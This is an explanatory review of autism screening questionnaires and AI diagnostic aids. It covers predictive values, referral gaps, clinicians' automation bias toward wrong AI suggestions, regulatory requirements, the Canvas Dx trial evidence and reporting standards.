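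The PPV also depends on when researchers count the diagnoses. For *Quantitative Checklist for Autism in Toddlers (Q-CHAT)* (2021), Allison, Matthews and colleagues posted the full 25-item form to the families of 13,070 British toddlers, and 3,770 replied. When the researchers assessed a sample of the toddlers soon afterwards, the PPV at a cut-off of 39 was 17% (95% interval 8% to 31%), which is about five false alarms for each autistic child found. After further assessments at about age 4 had identified more autistic children, the PPV was 28% (15% to 46%).

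## The clinician's part between a screening result and a diagnosis

A screening result does not settle whether someone is autistic, so a person has to decide what to do next. In a review in *Pediatric Investigation*, Kurmashev and Karaieva argue that much of the delay in diagnosing young children comes at this point, after a parent or doctor has raised a concern or the child has screened positive on a questionnaire.

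### After a positive result

In the Philadelphia network, parents whose toddler was due for a check-up filled in the M-CHAT on a tablet, and the score appeared in the child's electronic record. If the score was in the middle range, the doctor could open a follow-up interview from the record but didn't have to. American guidelines at the time called for referring a child who screened positive to early intervention (public services for toddlers with delays), to a hearing specialist, and for a full autism evaluation.

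Wallis, Guthrie and colleagues (2020), in *Adherence to screening and referral guidelines for autism spectrum disorder in toddlers*, examined the records of 4,442 toddlers in this network whose first score was positive. Of these, 473 scored too high to need the interview. Doctors and nurses interviewed the parents of 1,660 of the other 3,969 (42%), and only 100 of those children still screened positive. Including the children whose parents were not interviewed, 2,882 ended the visit with a positive result.

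| Outcome at that visit | Share of the 2,882 |
|---|---:|
| Already in early intervention | 26.3% |
| New referral to early intervention | 31.0% |
| Referral to a hearing specialist | 10.7% |
| Referral for an autism evaluation | 11.4% |
| At least one recommended referral | 40.2% |
| All recommended referrals | 3.7% |

Including referrals to speech and occupational therapists raises the 11.4% figure, but it counts only referrals made on the day. Also, 2,309 of the 2,882 children had middle-range scores and no interview. Many of them would probably have screened negative after one, so some doctors may have had good reason to wait. The 100 children who still screened positive after the interview are a fairer test, and only 48% of them got a referral for an autism evaluation.

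After adjusting for other factors, Wallis and colleagues also found that doctors were less likely to refer Asian children than white children for an autism evaluation, and less likely to refer children whose families spoke a language other than English at home. A screening tool that was equally accurate for all these children would not remove these differences in referral.

Many families who get a referral never complete an assessment. Kurmashev and Karaieva describe a trial in which staff helped families through the next steps after a positive screen. With this help, 15 of 142 children (11%) had an autism evaluation, compared with 5 of 133 (4%) without it. *Navigating the Challenges* describes a small childcare pilot in which 7 of 15 children screened positive on at least one questionnaire. The researchers lost contact with three of these children and evaluated the other four. Two were autistic,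 one had a communication disorder and one was developing typically.

Those who stay in the system often wait a long time. Kurmashev and Karaieva cite an average of 26.9 months between a child's first developmental screening and an autism diagnosis in a large American dataset. In one British study, a diagnosis took 375 days and required 11.5 hours of professional time per child.

An adult who scores 6 on the ASDTests app has even less support, because no clinician sees the result unless the person books an appointment. The doctor must then agree to refer them, and a clinic must accept the referral. The app's public records include nothing after the score, so nobody can calculate how many users had a referral accepted.

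### After a negative result

A negative result usually leads to no follow-up, so catching a missed case depends on someone continuing to watch the child. In Australia, adding another check at 42 months raised the SACS-R programme's sensitivity from 61.5% to 96.1%, according to Kurmashev and Karaieva. A negative score also gives doctors another reason to reassure parents. Kurmashev and Karaieva cite a survey covering 1,420 autistic children in the United States, in which diagnosis took longer when the doctor had responded to the parents' first concerns with reassurance than when the doctor had acted on them.

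A quick look at the child is also an unreliable safeguard. BYU News' *Study in Pediatrics* describes research in which many autistic children behaved mostly typically when observed for 10 to 20 minutes, about the length of a check-up. Partly because of such misses, American families often learn late that their child is autistic. Children were 5.3 years old on average when someone first told their families, and *Pediatric Autism Identification in Primary Care From 2013 to 2023* (2026) found that this average stayed stable over that decade.

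An adult who scores one point below the app's cut-off may stop seeking a diagnosis after being told that they have no autistic traits. According to Kurmashev and Karaieva's summary, NICE advises clinicians not to use such tools either to confirm or to exclude autism.

### Three uses of the same score

The same number can do different kinds of harm, depending on what a service uses it for.

| Use | If the score is too high | If the score is too low |
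|---|---|---|
| Advice to seek an assessment | Needless worry, and an appointment someone else could have had | The person stops looking for help |
| Priority on a waiting list | The person moves ahead of others who need help more | An autistic person waits longer, often without knowing why |
| Aid to diagnosis | A wrong diagnosis, while the real cause of the difficulties goes untreated | The clinic closes the case, and later doctors rely on its decision |

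A full assessment can correct a false alarm from an advice tool, but errors in a diagnostic aid are harder to correct because there may be no further assessment.

Using the score to order a waiting list can delay diagnosis for autistic people with low scores, even though everyone is still seen eventually. Suppose the 425 adults in the Maudsley clinic data had all joined the queue at once, and staff had first seen those who scored 6 or more on the AQ-10. Then 79 people who were not autistic would have been seen before 71 who were. At the clinic's actual pace, the first person who scored below 6 would have waited about three years.

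A graded result can at least keep the top group small. Family paediatricians in Lombardy, Italy, screened 58,419 toddlers and rated 0.4% of them "high risk", 0.9% "medium risk" and 2.6% "generic risk", according to *Rising to the Challenge of Early Screening in Primary Health Care*. However, the people most likely to be autistic are not always the ones who need help most urgently. An adult with a moderate score who has just lost their job may need help sooner than someone with a high score who is coping well.

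### What an overseeing clinician needs

Developers often respond to concerns about errors by saying that a clinician will make the final decision. This is a safeguard only if the clinician has more information than the percentage the tool displays.

Suppose a family doctor sees "autism likelihood: 4%" for a toddler. The doctor needs to see the parent's answers, because the parent may have misread a question. They also need to know whether the tool was trained on diagnoses or questionnaire scores, since the 4% may be the chance of scoring positive on the questionnaire, not of being autistic. They need time to ask about early development, hearing, nursery and other possible explanations (for an adult, these would include anxiety). And they must be able to override the score by referring the child, which they can't do if the local clinic automatically rejects anyone below the cut-off.

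The clinician should also record the reason for following or overriding the result. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, supports a recommendation that clinicians be able to justify their choice on grounds other than the system's suggestion. Such notes would also let a service count how often its staff disagree with the tool.

Even a careful clinician can't detect every fault from individual cases. Sánchez gives the example of a sepsis warning model that hundreds of American hospitals used before anyone had tested it independently. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases. Doctors had seen its alerts one patient at a time, which made the pattern hard to notice. A cut-off one point too high in an autism tool would be just as hard to spot, so someone also has to check results and later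 diagnoses across many patients.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Oversight can fail even when the clinician has all the questionnaire answers. If the model only repeats the questionnaire's scoring rule, its positive result adds no evidence to a positive questionnaire score, but the clinician may take it as confirmation from a second source.

The correct calculation for two pieces of evidence is

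final odds = starting odds × LR(questionnaire) × LR(model, given the questionnaire).

LR is the likelihood ratio, and the last LR compares autistic and non-autistic people *who have the same questionnaire result*. When that result is positive, a model that repeats it is positive for everyone in both groups, so the ratio is 1 and the odds do not change.

The POSI is a short parent questionnaire about a toddler's social behaviour. Healio's *POSI score can help pediatricians refer toddlers for autism evaluation* (2025) gives it a sensitivity of 76.5%, a specificity of 81.4% and a positive predictive value of 17.5% at 24 months, so a doctor who treated a positive result as a diagnosis would usually be wrong. These figures imply that a positive result multiplies the odds of autism by 0.765/0.186, or 4.1, and that about 4.9% of the children were autistic.

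| Result | Chance before the test | Counted once | Wrongly counted twice |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Positive | 4.9% | 17.5% | 47% |
| Negative | 4.9% | 1.5% | 0.4% |

Double counting makes a result that is probably a false alarm look like a nearly even chance of autism. It also makes a negative result more reassuring than it should be, which may do more harm because a negative result rarely leads to another check.

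A follow-up interview can add information because the parent explains their answers and gives examples. In the routine screening reported in *Screening for Autism Spectrum Disorder in Toddlers*, a positive interview multiplied the odds of autism by a further 5.9, assuming the interview missed no autistic children.

A model can also be worth using when its only inputs are the ten questionnaire answers. If its developers trained it on clinical diagnoses, it may predict a diagnosis from those answers better than a simple total does. The clinician should then use the model's likelihood ratio instead of the questionnaire's, because multiplying the two would count the same answers twice.

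### How clinicians respond to wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a computer's suggestion too much. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, in which a clinician follows wrong advice despite evidence against it, from errors of omission, in which a clinician fails to act because the system gave no prompt. In autism screening, false positives can lead to errors of commission and false negatives to errors of omission.

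In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 21 doctors and trainees the records of four real children each and asked whether they would refer each child for an autism evaluation. For two of the four, a program underlined sentences that matched the DSM-5 criteria and suggested a diagnosis. The researchers had deliberately included two children for whom the suggestion was wrong.

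| Decisions | Still in training | Training complete |
|---|---:|---:|
| Without the program | 65% correct (of 20) | 68% correct (of 22) |
| Program's suggestion right | 69% correct (of 16) | 56% correct (of 16) |
| Program's suggestion wrong | 0% correct (of 4) | 67% correct (of 6) |

The 0% comes from only four decisions, so the true figure could be nearly 50%. The children for whom the program made wrong suggestions may also have been harder to judge. Leroy and colleagues conclude that correct suggestions can help inexperienced clinicians, but the trainees did only slightly better with a correct suggestion (69%) than without the program (65%). Participants tended to be more confident when they had the program, and they were no less confident when its suggestion was wrong.

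One record included a sentence, left in by mistake, stating that the child had autism. The program suggested that the child did not. Only two of the six people who saw the suggestion decided correctly, compared with three of the six who did not see it. These numbers are too small to show that the suggestion affected decisions, but even a plain statement in the notes did not reliably prevent wrong ones.

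Larger experiments in other areas of medicine support the concern. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on using AI critically. They diagnosed six written cases and were free to consult ChatGPT's suggestions. Doctors offered error-free suggestions scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those offered suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. The errors lowered scores despite the course, but because every doctor had taken it, the trial can't show whether it helped.

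Experience gives clinicians some protection against wrong AI suggestions. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The system was wrong in 12 of 40 cases, far more often than systems in clinical use. In another experiment, ten readers found 71% of certain cancers without AI but only 39% when an AI system had failed to mark them. Clinicians could make the same error of omission with an autistic child whose screening score was reassuring.

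Clinicians may not correct an AI system's mistake even after seeing how patients respond to treatment. In the *Doctors vs. Algorithms* experiments, an AI system wrongly classified some patients as more sensitive to a treatment. Doctors gave those patients the treatment more often and judged it more effective for them, even though the recoveries they saw showed no difference. In the second experiment, the treatment did not work for anyone.

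Doctors can make the same mistake as an AI assistant without seeing its suggestion, so agreement with a wrong suggestion is not always automation bias. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, measured this in 260 simulated consultations by 13 family doctors. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if the doctor could see the suggestion and 38.8% of the time if it was hidden, a difference that was not statistically significant. Overall, the assistant increased how often doctors included the correct diagnosis in a list of up to three, from 62.3% of consultations to 74.6%.

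People also make the opposite error of disregarding correct suggestions. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, examiners did this and reached a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases. The trust people report can also differ from how they act. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, the participants, mostly nursing staff, trusted incorrect recommendations less on average but still accepted half of them. By contrast, 223 dermatologists in an earlier experiment relied mainly on their own judgement.

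Most of this evidence comes from written cases and simulations. One trial with real patients, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, found no sign in doctors' notes that they had copied the chatbot's assessments. That is reassuring about everyday use, but the comparison did not test what doctors do when the advice is wrong.

### Whether explanations help

Evidence is mixed on whether showing clinicians why a model reached its result helps them notice when it is wrong. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 experiments and real-world studies. Of the 13 that measured how explanations affected performance, five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline. In three studies, explanations made people more likely to accept wrong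 advice.

*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* cites an experiment in which radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions when the system highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had influenced it. A radiologist can check a highlighted area by looking at it. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, showing a highlighted image together with the AI's decision raised accuracy by 13.4 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.8 points when the AI was wrong. Among students, wrong advice lowered accuracy by 9.6 points.

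An explanation from a questionnaire model may give the clinician nothing new to check. For example, it might attribute a child's high score to rarely pointing and not pretending in play, both of which the parent has just reported on the form. Such an explanation accurately describes the model, but it would be more useful to tell the clinician that the training labels came from questionnaire scores.

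Warnings about likely errors may work better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) randomised 72 doctors trained in AI. All could consult ChatGPT's suggestions, half of which contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's usual accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each suggestion, based on ratings from three other AI models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

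This method depends on the other models making different mistakes. Three autism classifiers trained on the same questionnaire labels would nearly always agree, so the traffic light would be green even when all three were wrong about the person.

Jackson and colleagues cite an experiment in which people agreed with an AI system more often when its output was worded as an instruction than as a neutral description of its finding. A screening result worded as "seven of ten answers scored a point" leaves a doctor more room for judgement than one worded as "refer".

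### When a tool should not give an answer

A tool can abstain, giving no result in uncertain cases and leaving them to a person. For example, a developer might set it to report a negative result when the estimated probability of autism is below 10%, a positive one when it is above 80%, and nothing in between. The tool's accuracy will then usually look better because the hardest cases are left out, so the developer should also report how many people got no result. Arslan and Gül report that Canvas Dx, an authorised diagnostic aid, gives a definite result in only about a third of referred cases.

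Rasool (2026), in *Balancing Human and AI Features for Digital Autism Diagnostics from Home Videos*, tested a hand-off from AI to people at an earlier stage. The study used 100 home videos, half of autistic children and half of non-autistic children. An AI system labelled facial emotions in 1,000 frames, and people supplied the label when the system could not or when its confidence was below a set threshold. A classifier then used these labels and other information to predict autism.

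At the highest threshold, vetted crowd workers labelled the facial expressions in 59.7% of the frames. The classifier's AUC was 0.76 with their help and 0.54 without it. Average sensitivity rose from 0.51 at the lowest threshold to 0.66 at the highest, where the classifier still missed about a third of the autistic children. The workers were not clinicians and did not assess the children. The result suggests that human labels may improve a model's inputs, but Rasool cautions that it does not isolate the effect of those labels or validate the method for diagnosis.

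Referring cases to a clinician when the model is uncertain works only if the model is uncertain about the cases it is likely to get wrong. A model that has relearned a questionnaire's scoring rule can be confident even one point from the cut-off, so it would never abstain. At the Maudsley clinic, such a model would have confidently classified as not autistic the 71 autistic adults who scored below the AQ-10 cut-off.

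Some cases should go to a clinician under fixed rules, whatever the model's confidence. These are cases where the child is outside the questionnaire's age range, an answer is missing, whoever filled in the form does not know the child well, or a parent or doctor is still worried after a negative result.

### The harm of waiting

The main argument for using an imperfect tool is that the present system also harms people. Contemporary Pediatrics (2026) notes that American families often need a diagnosis to get disability services and early therapy, and that long waits have led some states to train primary care providers to diagnose autism. Kurmashev and Karaieva cite a trial in which children whose parents began a support programme at 18 months made greater gains in language and daily living skills than those whose parents began at 27 months. They also cite a more recent review, which found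 that the benefits of very early support were not consistently large.

Screening may shorten the wait for some children. In one American health system, children with a positive M-CHAT were diagnosed at an average age of 38.5 months, compared with 48.5 months for other autistic children. The first group may have been diagnosed earlier because their signs were clearer. EXEL Magazine, published by Drexel University, reports stronger evidence from a comparison with usual care, in which standardised screening identified more autistic children at a younger age. Diana Robins, who directs the university's autism institute, helped develop the M-CHAT.

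A screening tool that produces many false alarms can lengthen the queue for diagnostic assessment. In a population where 1 toddler in 31 is autistic, the Saudi-trained four-question model would flag about 221 of every 1,000. Assessing them all at 11.5 hours each would take about 2,500 hours of professional time, or roughly a year and a half of one person's work, to find 27 autistic children.

Clinicians are divided on whether such tools save them work. In a Brazilian study that Kurmashev and Karaieva describe, 97 nursing staff tried the M-CHAT in routine care. Most felt able to use it, but 91% said it overloaded their work, and fewer than half wanted to continue. In Leroy and colleagues' experiment, 12 of the 21 doctors and trainees said they would use the program often, and 15 wanted it to check all the records at their workplace automatically, although the group had made no more correct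 decisions with it than without it.

Researchers have often asked parents and professionals about these tools rather than autistic people. *Feasibility and Acceptability of AI-Powered Tools for Early Autism Screening in Egypt*, for example, drew on 21 parents of autistic children and 28 health workers. Many autistic self-advocates object to describing autism as a "risk". They want identification to lead to support and understanding rather than to attempts to make a person seem less autistic, and they see little value in faster identification if no help follows.

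Some developers are working on tools for adults that gather a history as well as a score. In *Feasibility and Acceptability of an AI-Driven Conversational Platform*, Sadeghi Esfahlani, Prothero and colleagues (2026) studied a chatbot that helps adults exploring whether they are autistic describe their experiences and prepare for a referral. A good account of someone's childhood and daily difficulties would give the clinician information that the AQ-10 does not collect.

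Services can also reduce the harm of waiting, even without a more accurate tool. Kurmashev and Karaieva recommend starting support when a child's needs are clear, before the assessment is complete. A toddler who is not yet talking can begin speech therapy whether or not the eventual diagnosis is autism.

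## What regulators and reporting standards require as evidence

Whether the law requires any evidence for an autism tool depends mainly on what its maker says it is for. The same ten questions and program could be an unregulated quiz on one website and a medical device on another.

### When software becomes a medical device

In the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis. Regulators infer that purpose from the labelling, instructions and advertising, so a "not a diagnosis" disclaimer is unlikely to exempt an app whose website promises to detect autism. A classifier that has only been described in a journal article generally needs no authorisation, because the legal duties begin when someone supplies it for use.

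An information app explains autism or displays a questionnaire. A screening tool scores a person's answers and advises whether to seek an assessment, while a diagnostic aid gives a clinician a result to help make a diagnosis. The table shows how the law is likely to treat each, though this can depend on the details of the product.

| Product | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
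| Information app | Not a device | Not a device | Not a device |
| Screening tool | Possibly a device, with lenient treatment of simple symptom checklists | Usually a device, Class IIa or higher | Usually a device, often Class I |
| Diagnostic aid | A device; for autism in children, Class II and prescription only | A device, Class IIa or higher | A device, Class I or higher |

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), by policy, does not enforce its device rules for some symptom checklists that advise people when to see a doctor. An app that adds up AQ-10 answers and suggests an appointment is close to that description, but one that tells a parent there is an 87% probability of autism is much further from it. A separate exemption covers some software for health professionals, but only if they can independently review the basis of its advice.

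In the EU, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment belongs in Class IIa or higher, so an independent body must assess it before sale. Arslan and Gül found no AI-based autism screening device with a CE mark, the label showing that a product meets EU rules. They searched journal articles rather than a European device register, so they could have missed one.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, including medical devices that need this independent assessment. Developers must document how they labelled their training data and what they assume the data measure. Anyone selling a model trained on the app data would have to state that "Class/ASD" records a questionnaire score.

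These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date is for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. It should therefore apply to medical devices, which remain subject to medical device law in the meantime. The earlier date is for uses that the Act lists, such as deciding who is eligible for public healthcare services, so a public body that used an autism score in that way could face the duties sooner.

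British rules date from 2002 and are looser. Under guidance from the UK regulator, the MHRA, decision-support software is likely to count as a medical device even if it only performs a simple calculation. But much of this software falls into Class I, where makers declare their own compliance. The MHRA has said it plans to move some of this software into higher classes.

### Canvas Dx and its authorisation

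Sollis and colleagues describe Canvas Dx, from the American company Cognoa, as the first authorised diagnostic system for autism. It grew partly out of Wall and colleagues' work on shortening the ADI-R and ADOS. Bone and colleagues criticised that work for predicting an instrument's own classification. The criticism does not apply to Cognoa's main trial, which tested the finished device against specialists' diagnoses.

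The device in *Evaluation of an artificial intelligence-based medical device for diagnosis of autism* (Megerian, Dey and colleagues, 2022) combines 64 answers about each child. A parent or carer answers 18 or 21 questions, depending on the child's age, and uploads two short home videos. A trained analyst watches the videos and answers another 28 or 33 questions. A doctor or other health professional answers the last 13 or 15 after seeing the child in person or by video. None of them sees the others' answers.

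According to the FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *Cognoa ASD Diagnosis Aid Validation Study*, a model built from many decision trees turns the answers into a number from 1 to 6. A number above an upper threshold means "positive", one below a lower threshold means "negative", and anything in between gives no result, labelled "indeterminate" in later versions.

The FDA reviewed the device through its De Novo route, which is for new types of device with low to moderate risk. It granted authorisation in June 2021 and published the conditions in the Federal Register (2022). The maker of any device of this type must:

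- test it under the expected conditions of use, and report sensitivity, specificity and both predictive values against a reference method of diagnosis;
- describe the algorithm in detail and analyse software and security hazards;
- show that the intended users can operate it safely and correctly;
- explain on the label how it set the cut-offs, and state that the device is not a stand-alone diagnostic.

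Later devices of the same type must also meet these conditions, but they can use the shorter 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

Canvas Dx is for children aged 18 to 72 months whose parent, carer or health professional is concerned about developmental delay. The FDA's summary warns that results may be unreliable for children with epilepsy, fragile X syndrome, deafness, blindness and several other conditions, because the trial excluded them. Epilepsy and fragile X are more common among autistic children, so the warning applies to children who often need assessment.

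### What the main trial found

Megerian and colleagues enrolled 711 children at 14 sites in six American states. A parent, carer or health professional was concerned about each child's development, and none of the children had an autism diagnosis. The analysis covers the 425 who completed both the device's questions and a specialist assessment. Many of the others dropped out when the pandemic closed nine sites, and they had similar characteristics to the children who stayed.

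A specialist assessed each child against the DSM-5 criteria. A second specialist, who did not know the first one's conclusion, then reviewed the medical history and a video of the session. The two disagreed about 21% of the children, and a third specialist settled those cases. The third agreed with the reviewer in 57% of them, so about 12% of all the children received a final label that contradicted the specialist who had met them.

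| Device result | Autistic | Another condition, not autistic | No condition | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Positive | 63 | 15 | 0 | 78 |
| No result | 58 | 206 | 26 | 290 |
| Negative | 1 | 42 | 14 | 57 |
| Total | 122 | 263 | 40 | 425 |

The positive predictive value was 81% (95% interval 70% to 89%). The negative predictive value, the share of children with a negative result who were not autistic, was 98% (91% to 100%). Cognoa had agreed with the FDA on minimums of 65% and 85%, and both intervals lie above them. The 85% minimum was not demanding, because 71% of the children were not autistic and negative results assigned at random would have been right that often.

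The main weakness is that the device gave no result for 68% of the children. The published sensitivity of 98% and specificity of 79% exclude them. Megerian and colleagues write that if the device could not withhold a result, sensitivity would fall to 51.6% and specificity to 18.5%. But they calculate those figures by counting all 290 children without a result as errors, and any answer the device gave would have been right for some of them. The table below shows what happens to sensitivity and specificity if all 290 get the same answer.

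| Children without a result | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---:|---:|
| Left out | 98.4% | 78.9% |
| Counted as negative | 51.6% | 95.0% |
| Counted as positive | 99.2% | 18.5% |

The device therefore gave a positive result to about half of the autistic children and 5% of the non-autistic children. It ruled out autism in fewer than a fifth of the non-autistic children. Of the children who got no result, 20% were autistic, compared with 29% of the whole sample, so getting no result was slight evidence against autism.

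Megerian and colleagues found no difference in performance by sex, ethnicity, income or parents' education, but they judged this by whether the confidence intervals overlapped, which is a weak test. Positive results were correct for 12 of 20 girls (60%) and 51 of 58 boys (88%), and Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives p = 0.02 for the difference. The device may not be worse at assessing girls, since a smaller share of them may have been autistic. The trial paper includes these results by sex, although Arslan and Gül's review lists the device as having none.

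Arslan and Gül also warn that company-sponsored trials tend to produce optimistic results. Seven of the trial's 20 authors listed Cognoa as an affiliation. One of them, Sharief Taraman, was its chief executive by 2025, according to Innolitics' *Canvas Dx*, which reproduces a later FDA clearance. Megerian and colleagues registered the trial in advance and used blinded reviewers, which leaves less room for bias, but they say others need to replicate it.

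The FDA listed earlier diagnosis among the device's benefits on weak evidence. Its summary compares the trial's average age of 2.8 years with a national average age at diagnosis of 4.3 years. The trial admitted only children under six, while the national figure includes people diagnosed much later, so the difference does not show that the device speeds up diagnosis.

The trial also did not test whether doctors make better diagnoses with the device than without it. The FDA's conditions require evidence that users can understand the results, but not evidence that the results improve their decisions.

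### Results since the authorisation

In 2023, Cognoa changed the thresholds so that more children would get a result. *An analysis of the real world performance* (Salomon, Heinz and colleagues, 2025) then examined the first 254 prescriptions. Two smaller studies followed children in ordinary care. *Integration of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Autism Diagnostic Device* (Sohl, Linstead and colleagues, 2025) involved specially trained primary care doctors in Missouri. *Integration of an FDA-Authorized Digital Autism Diagnostic Tool* (Resnik, Lane and Turnacioglu, 2026) took place in a specialist clinic in Washington, DC.

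| Study | Children | Share autistic | Share given a result | Wrong results | Did those making the diagnosis know the result? |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Main trial | 425 | 29% | 32% | 16 of 135 | No |
| First prescriptions | 254 | 55% | 63% | 10 of 160 | No, but they used the same answers and videos |
| Missouri primary care | 80 | 60% | 53% | 0 of 42 | Yes |
| Washington clinic | 28 | 68% | 79% | 2 of 22 | Yes |

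Salomon and colleagues report a positive predictive value of 92%, up from 81% in the trial. Nearly all of that increase comes from the higher share of autistic children in their sample. A positive result multiplied the odds of autism by 10.1, compared with 10.4 in the trial. If 29% of the children had been autistic, as in the trial, the positive predictive value would have been about 80%. The tool improved because the share of children who got a result doubled, with little loss of accuracy.

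That comparison uses a weaker reference standard than the trial's. Specialists made their diagnoses from the answers and videos that the device had used, without meeting the child. If a parent's answers were misleading, the specialists and the device could make the same mistake. The researchers also had the prescribing clinician's diagnosis for 39 of the children without a result, and it differed from the specialists' in nine cases.

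The perfect agreement in Missouri is weaker evidence of the device's accuracy because the doctors considered its result before making their diagnosis. The device also gave a negative result to only 2 of the 32 children who were not autistic, so it did little to help rule autism out. Cognoa sponsored the study and paid for the devices.

Sohl and colleagues report an average of 39 days from enrolment to an autism diagnosis, compared with typical waits of 180 to 264 days at nearby specialist centres. But the doctors had already trained to diagnose autism themselves, and they reached a diagnosis even when the device gave no result. Much of the time saved may come from avoiding the specialist queue. A comparison with similar doctors working without the device would show how much of the saving came from the device.

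Resnik and colleagues acknowledge that their specialists knew the result and that this could have inflated agreement. Only five of the children who got a result were not autistic, so the specificity of 80% has an interval from 38% to 96%. One clinician said the device had confirmed the diagnosis but not necessarily changed it, and suggested it might be more useful to less specialised staff.

In April 2025, the FDA cleared a plan that allows Cognoa to move the thresholds, retrain the model and add questions without a new application each time. Cognoa must test each change, but it submitted no new clinical study with the plan. Although such plans let a company fix a weak model sooner, they also mean that the 2022 trial may have tested a different version from the one a doctor is using. The label should therefore show the version number with that version's latest results.

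### How a typical app-data classifier compares

Ben Ammar and Karamti use four representative papers to summarise the usual practice in machine-learning studies of the public questionnaire data. The table compares that practice with the evidence for Canvas Dx.

| Evidence | Canvas Dx | Typical classifier trained on ASDTests data |
|---|---|---|
| Stated use | Aid to diagnosis for children with developmental concerns | "Detection" or diagnosis, without a clear limit |
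| People tested | Children with developmental concerns at 14 sites | App users whose reasons for answering are mostly unknown |
| Inputs | Parent, video analyst and health professional | Ten answers from one person, plus personal details |
| What counts as autism | Majority view of up to three specialists | A questionnaire score at or above a cut-off |
| Separation of inputs and label | Specialists made their own assessment | The label comes from the inputs |
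| Targets set in advance | Minimum predictive values | Usually none |
| Uncertainty | Confidence intervals, and an option to give no result | Accuracy without intervals, and an answer for everyone |
| Results by group | Reported, but many groups are small | Usually missing |
| Test with intended users | Simulated use by primary care doctors | Usually none |
| Access to the data | On request, under an agreement | Public |

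The classifier is better only on the last line. Outsiders cannot check Cognoa's records as they have checked the app data.

The problems in these rows also differ in how easily a developer could fix them. A developer can add confidence intervals in an afternoon, but replacing the label requires clinicians to assess the people who answered the questionnaire.

### What the reporting standards ask

Researchers have written three guidelines for this kind of study. One of them, TRIPOD+AI (2024), is a 27-item checklist for papers that develop or test a prediction model. Its items cover the intended use and users, the source of the data, how the outcome was defined, and why the sample was large enough. Ben Ammar and Karamti note that such standards increasingly call for confidence intervals, calibration and subgroup results as well.

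PROBAST+AI (2025), an update of the PROBAST checklist, has 16 questions about how researchers built a model and 18 about how they tested it. STARD-AI (2025) is for studies that compare an AI test with a reference standard. Researchers who follow it report who took part, why they chose that reference standard, whether the assessors knew the test result, and what happened to people with missing or unclear results.

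| Fault | Question that would expose it | Guideline |
|---|---|---|
| The label comes from the ten answers | Were the model's inputs part of the definition of the outcome? | PROBAST+AI |
| Nobody assessed the participants for autism | What was the reference standard, and why did the researchers choose it? | STARD-AI |
| Worried families chose to use the app | How did people enter the study, and do they resemble the intended users? | All three |
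| The file is too small | How did the researchers decide on the sample size? | TRIPOD+AI, PROBAST+AI |
| Artificial records leaked into the test set | How did the researchers divide the data and handle unequal classes? | TRIPOD+AI, PROBAST+AI |
| The probabilities are wrong | Did the researchers measure calibration? | TRIPOD+AI, PROBAST+AI |

A paper could state plainly that its label is a Q-CHAT-10 score, complete every item of TRIPOD+AI, and still present a model that only reproduces the score. However, a reviewer or clinician would see this on the first reading. PROBAST+AI also covers whether a study fits the reader's own question, so someone looking for a model that predicts diagnoses would have to mark this one as unsuitable.

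The guidelines apply equally to authorised devices. The main weakness of both the Missouri and Washington studies concerns what the assessors knew, which is one of the items STARD-AI covers.

### What each claim needs

The table below combines the legal conditions, guidelines and studies above. No regulator has adopted it, and a particular product may need more.

| Claim | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|
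| "Reproduces the score" | The exact questions, scoring and cut-off; correct results for all 1,024 combinations of ten yes-or-no answers; a stated rule for missing answers |
| "Shortens the form" | Agreement with the full form among new people; a comparison with simply stopping once the result is certain; the accuracy of both forms against clinical diagnosis, including for each sex and language |
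| "Prioritises referrals" | Everyone referred to a real service over a set period, with diagnoses and urgency of need recorded; calibration in that service; a comparison with the current queue, including how long autistic people with low scores would wait |
| "Aids diagnosis" | A prospective study of the intended patients, including those with similar conditions; independent diagnosis by clinicians who do not know the result; predictive values with intervals; a count of everyone who got no result; a test of clinicians' decisions with and without the tool; new checks after each change |

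The last row includes evidence of the effect on clinicians' decisions, which the FDA did not require for Canvas Dx. It is included because of the experiments on wrong AI advice.

Developers of free tools could object, with some justification, that only companies can afford such studies and that families with no specialist nearby would be left without any tool. Canvas Dx requires a prescription, a smartphone and trained video analysts, and Megerian and colleagues say they lack the cost data to judge whether low-income families could get it. Arslan and Gül found no studies of AI screening tools from sub-Saharan Africa or South Asia, where specialists are often scarce.

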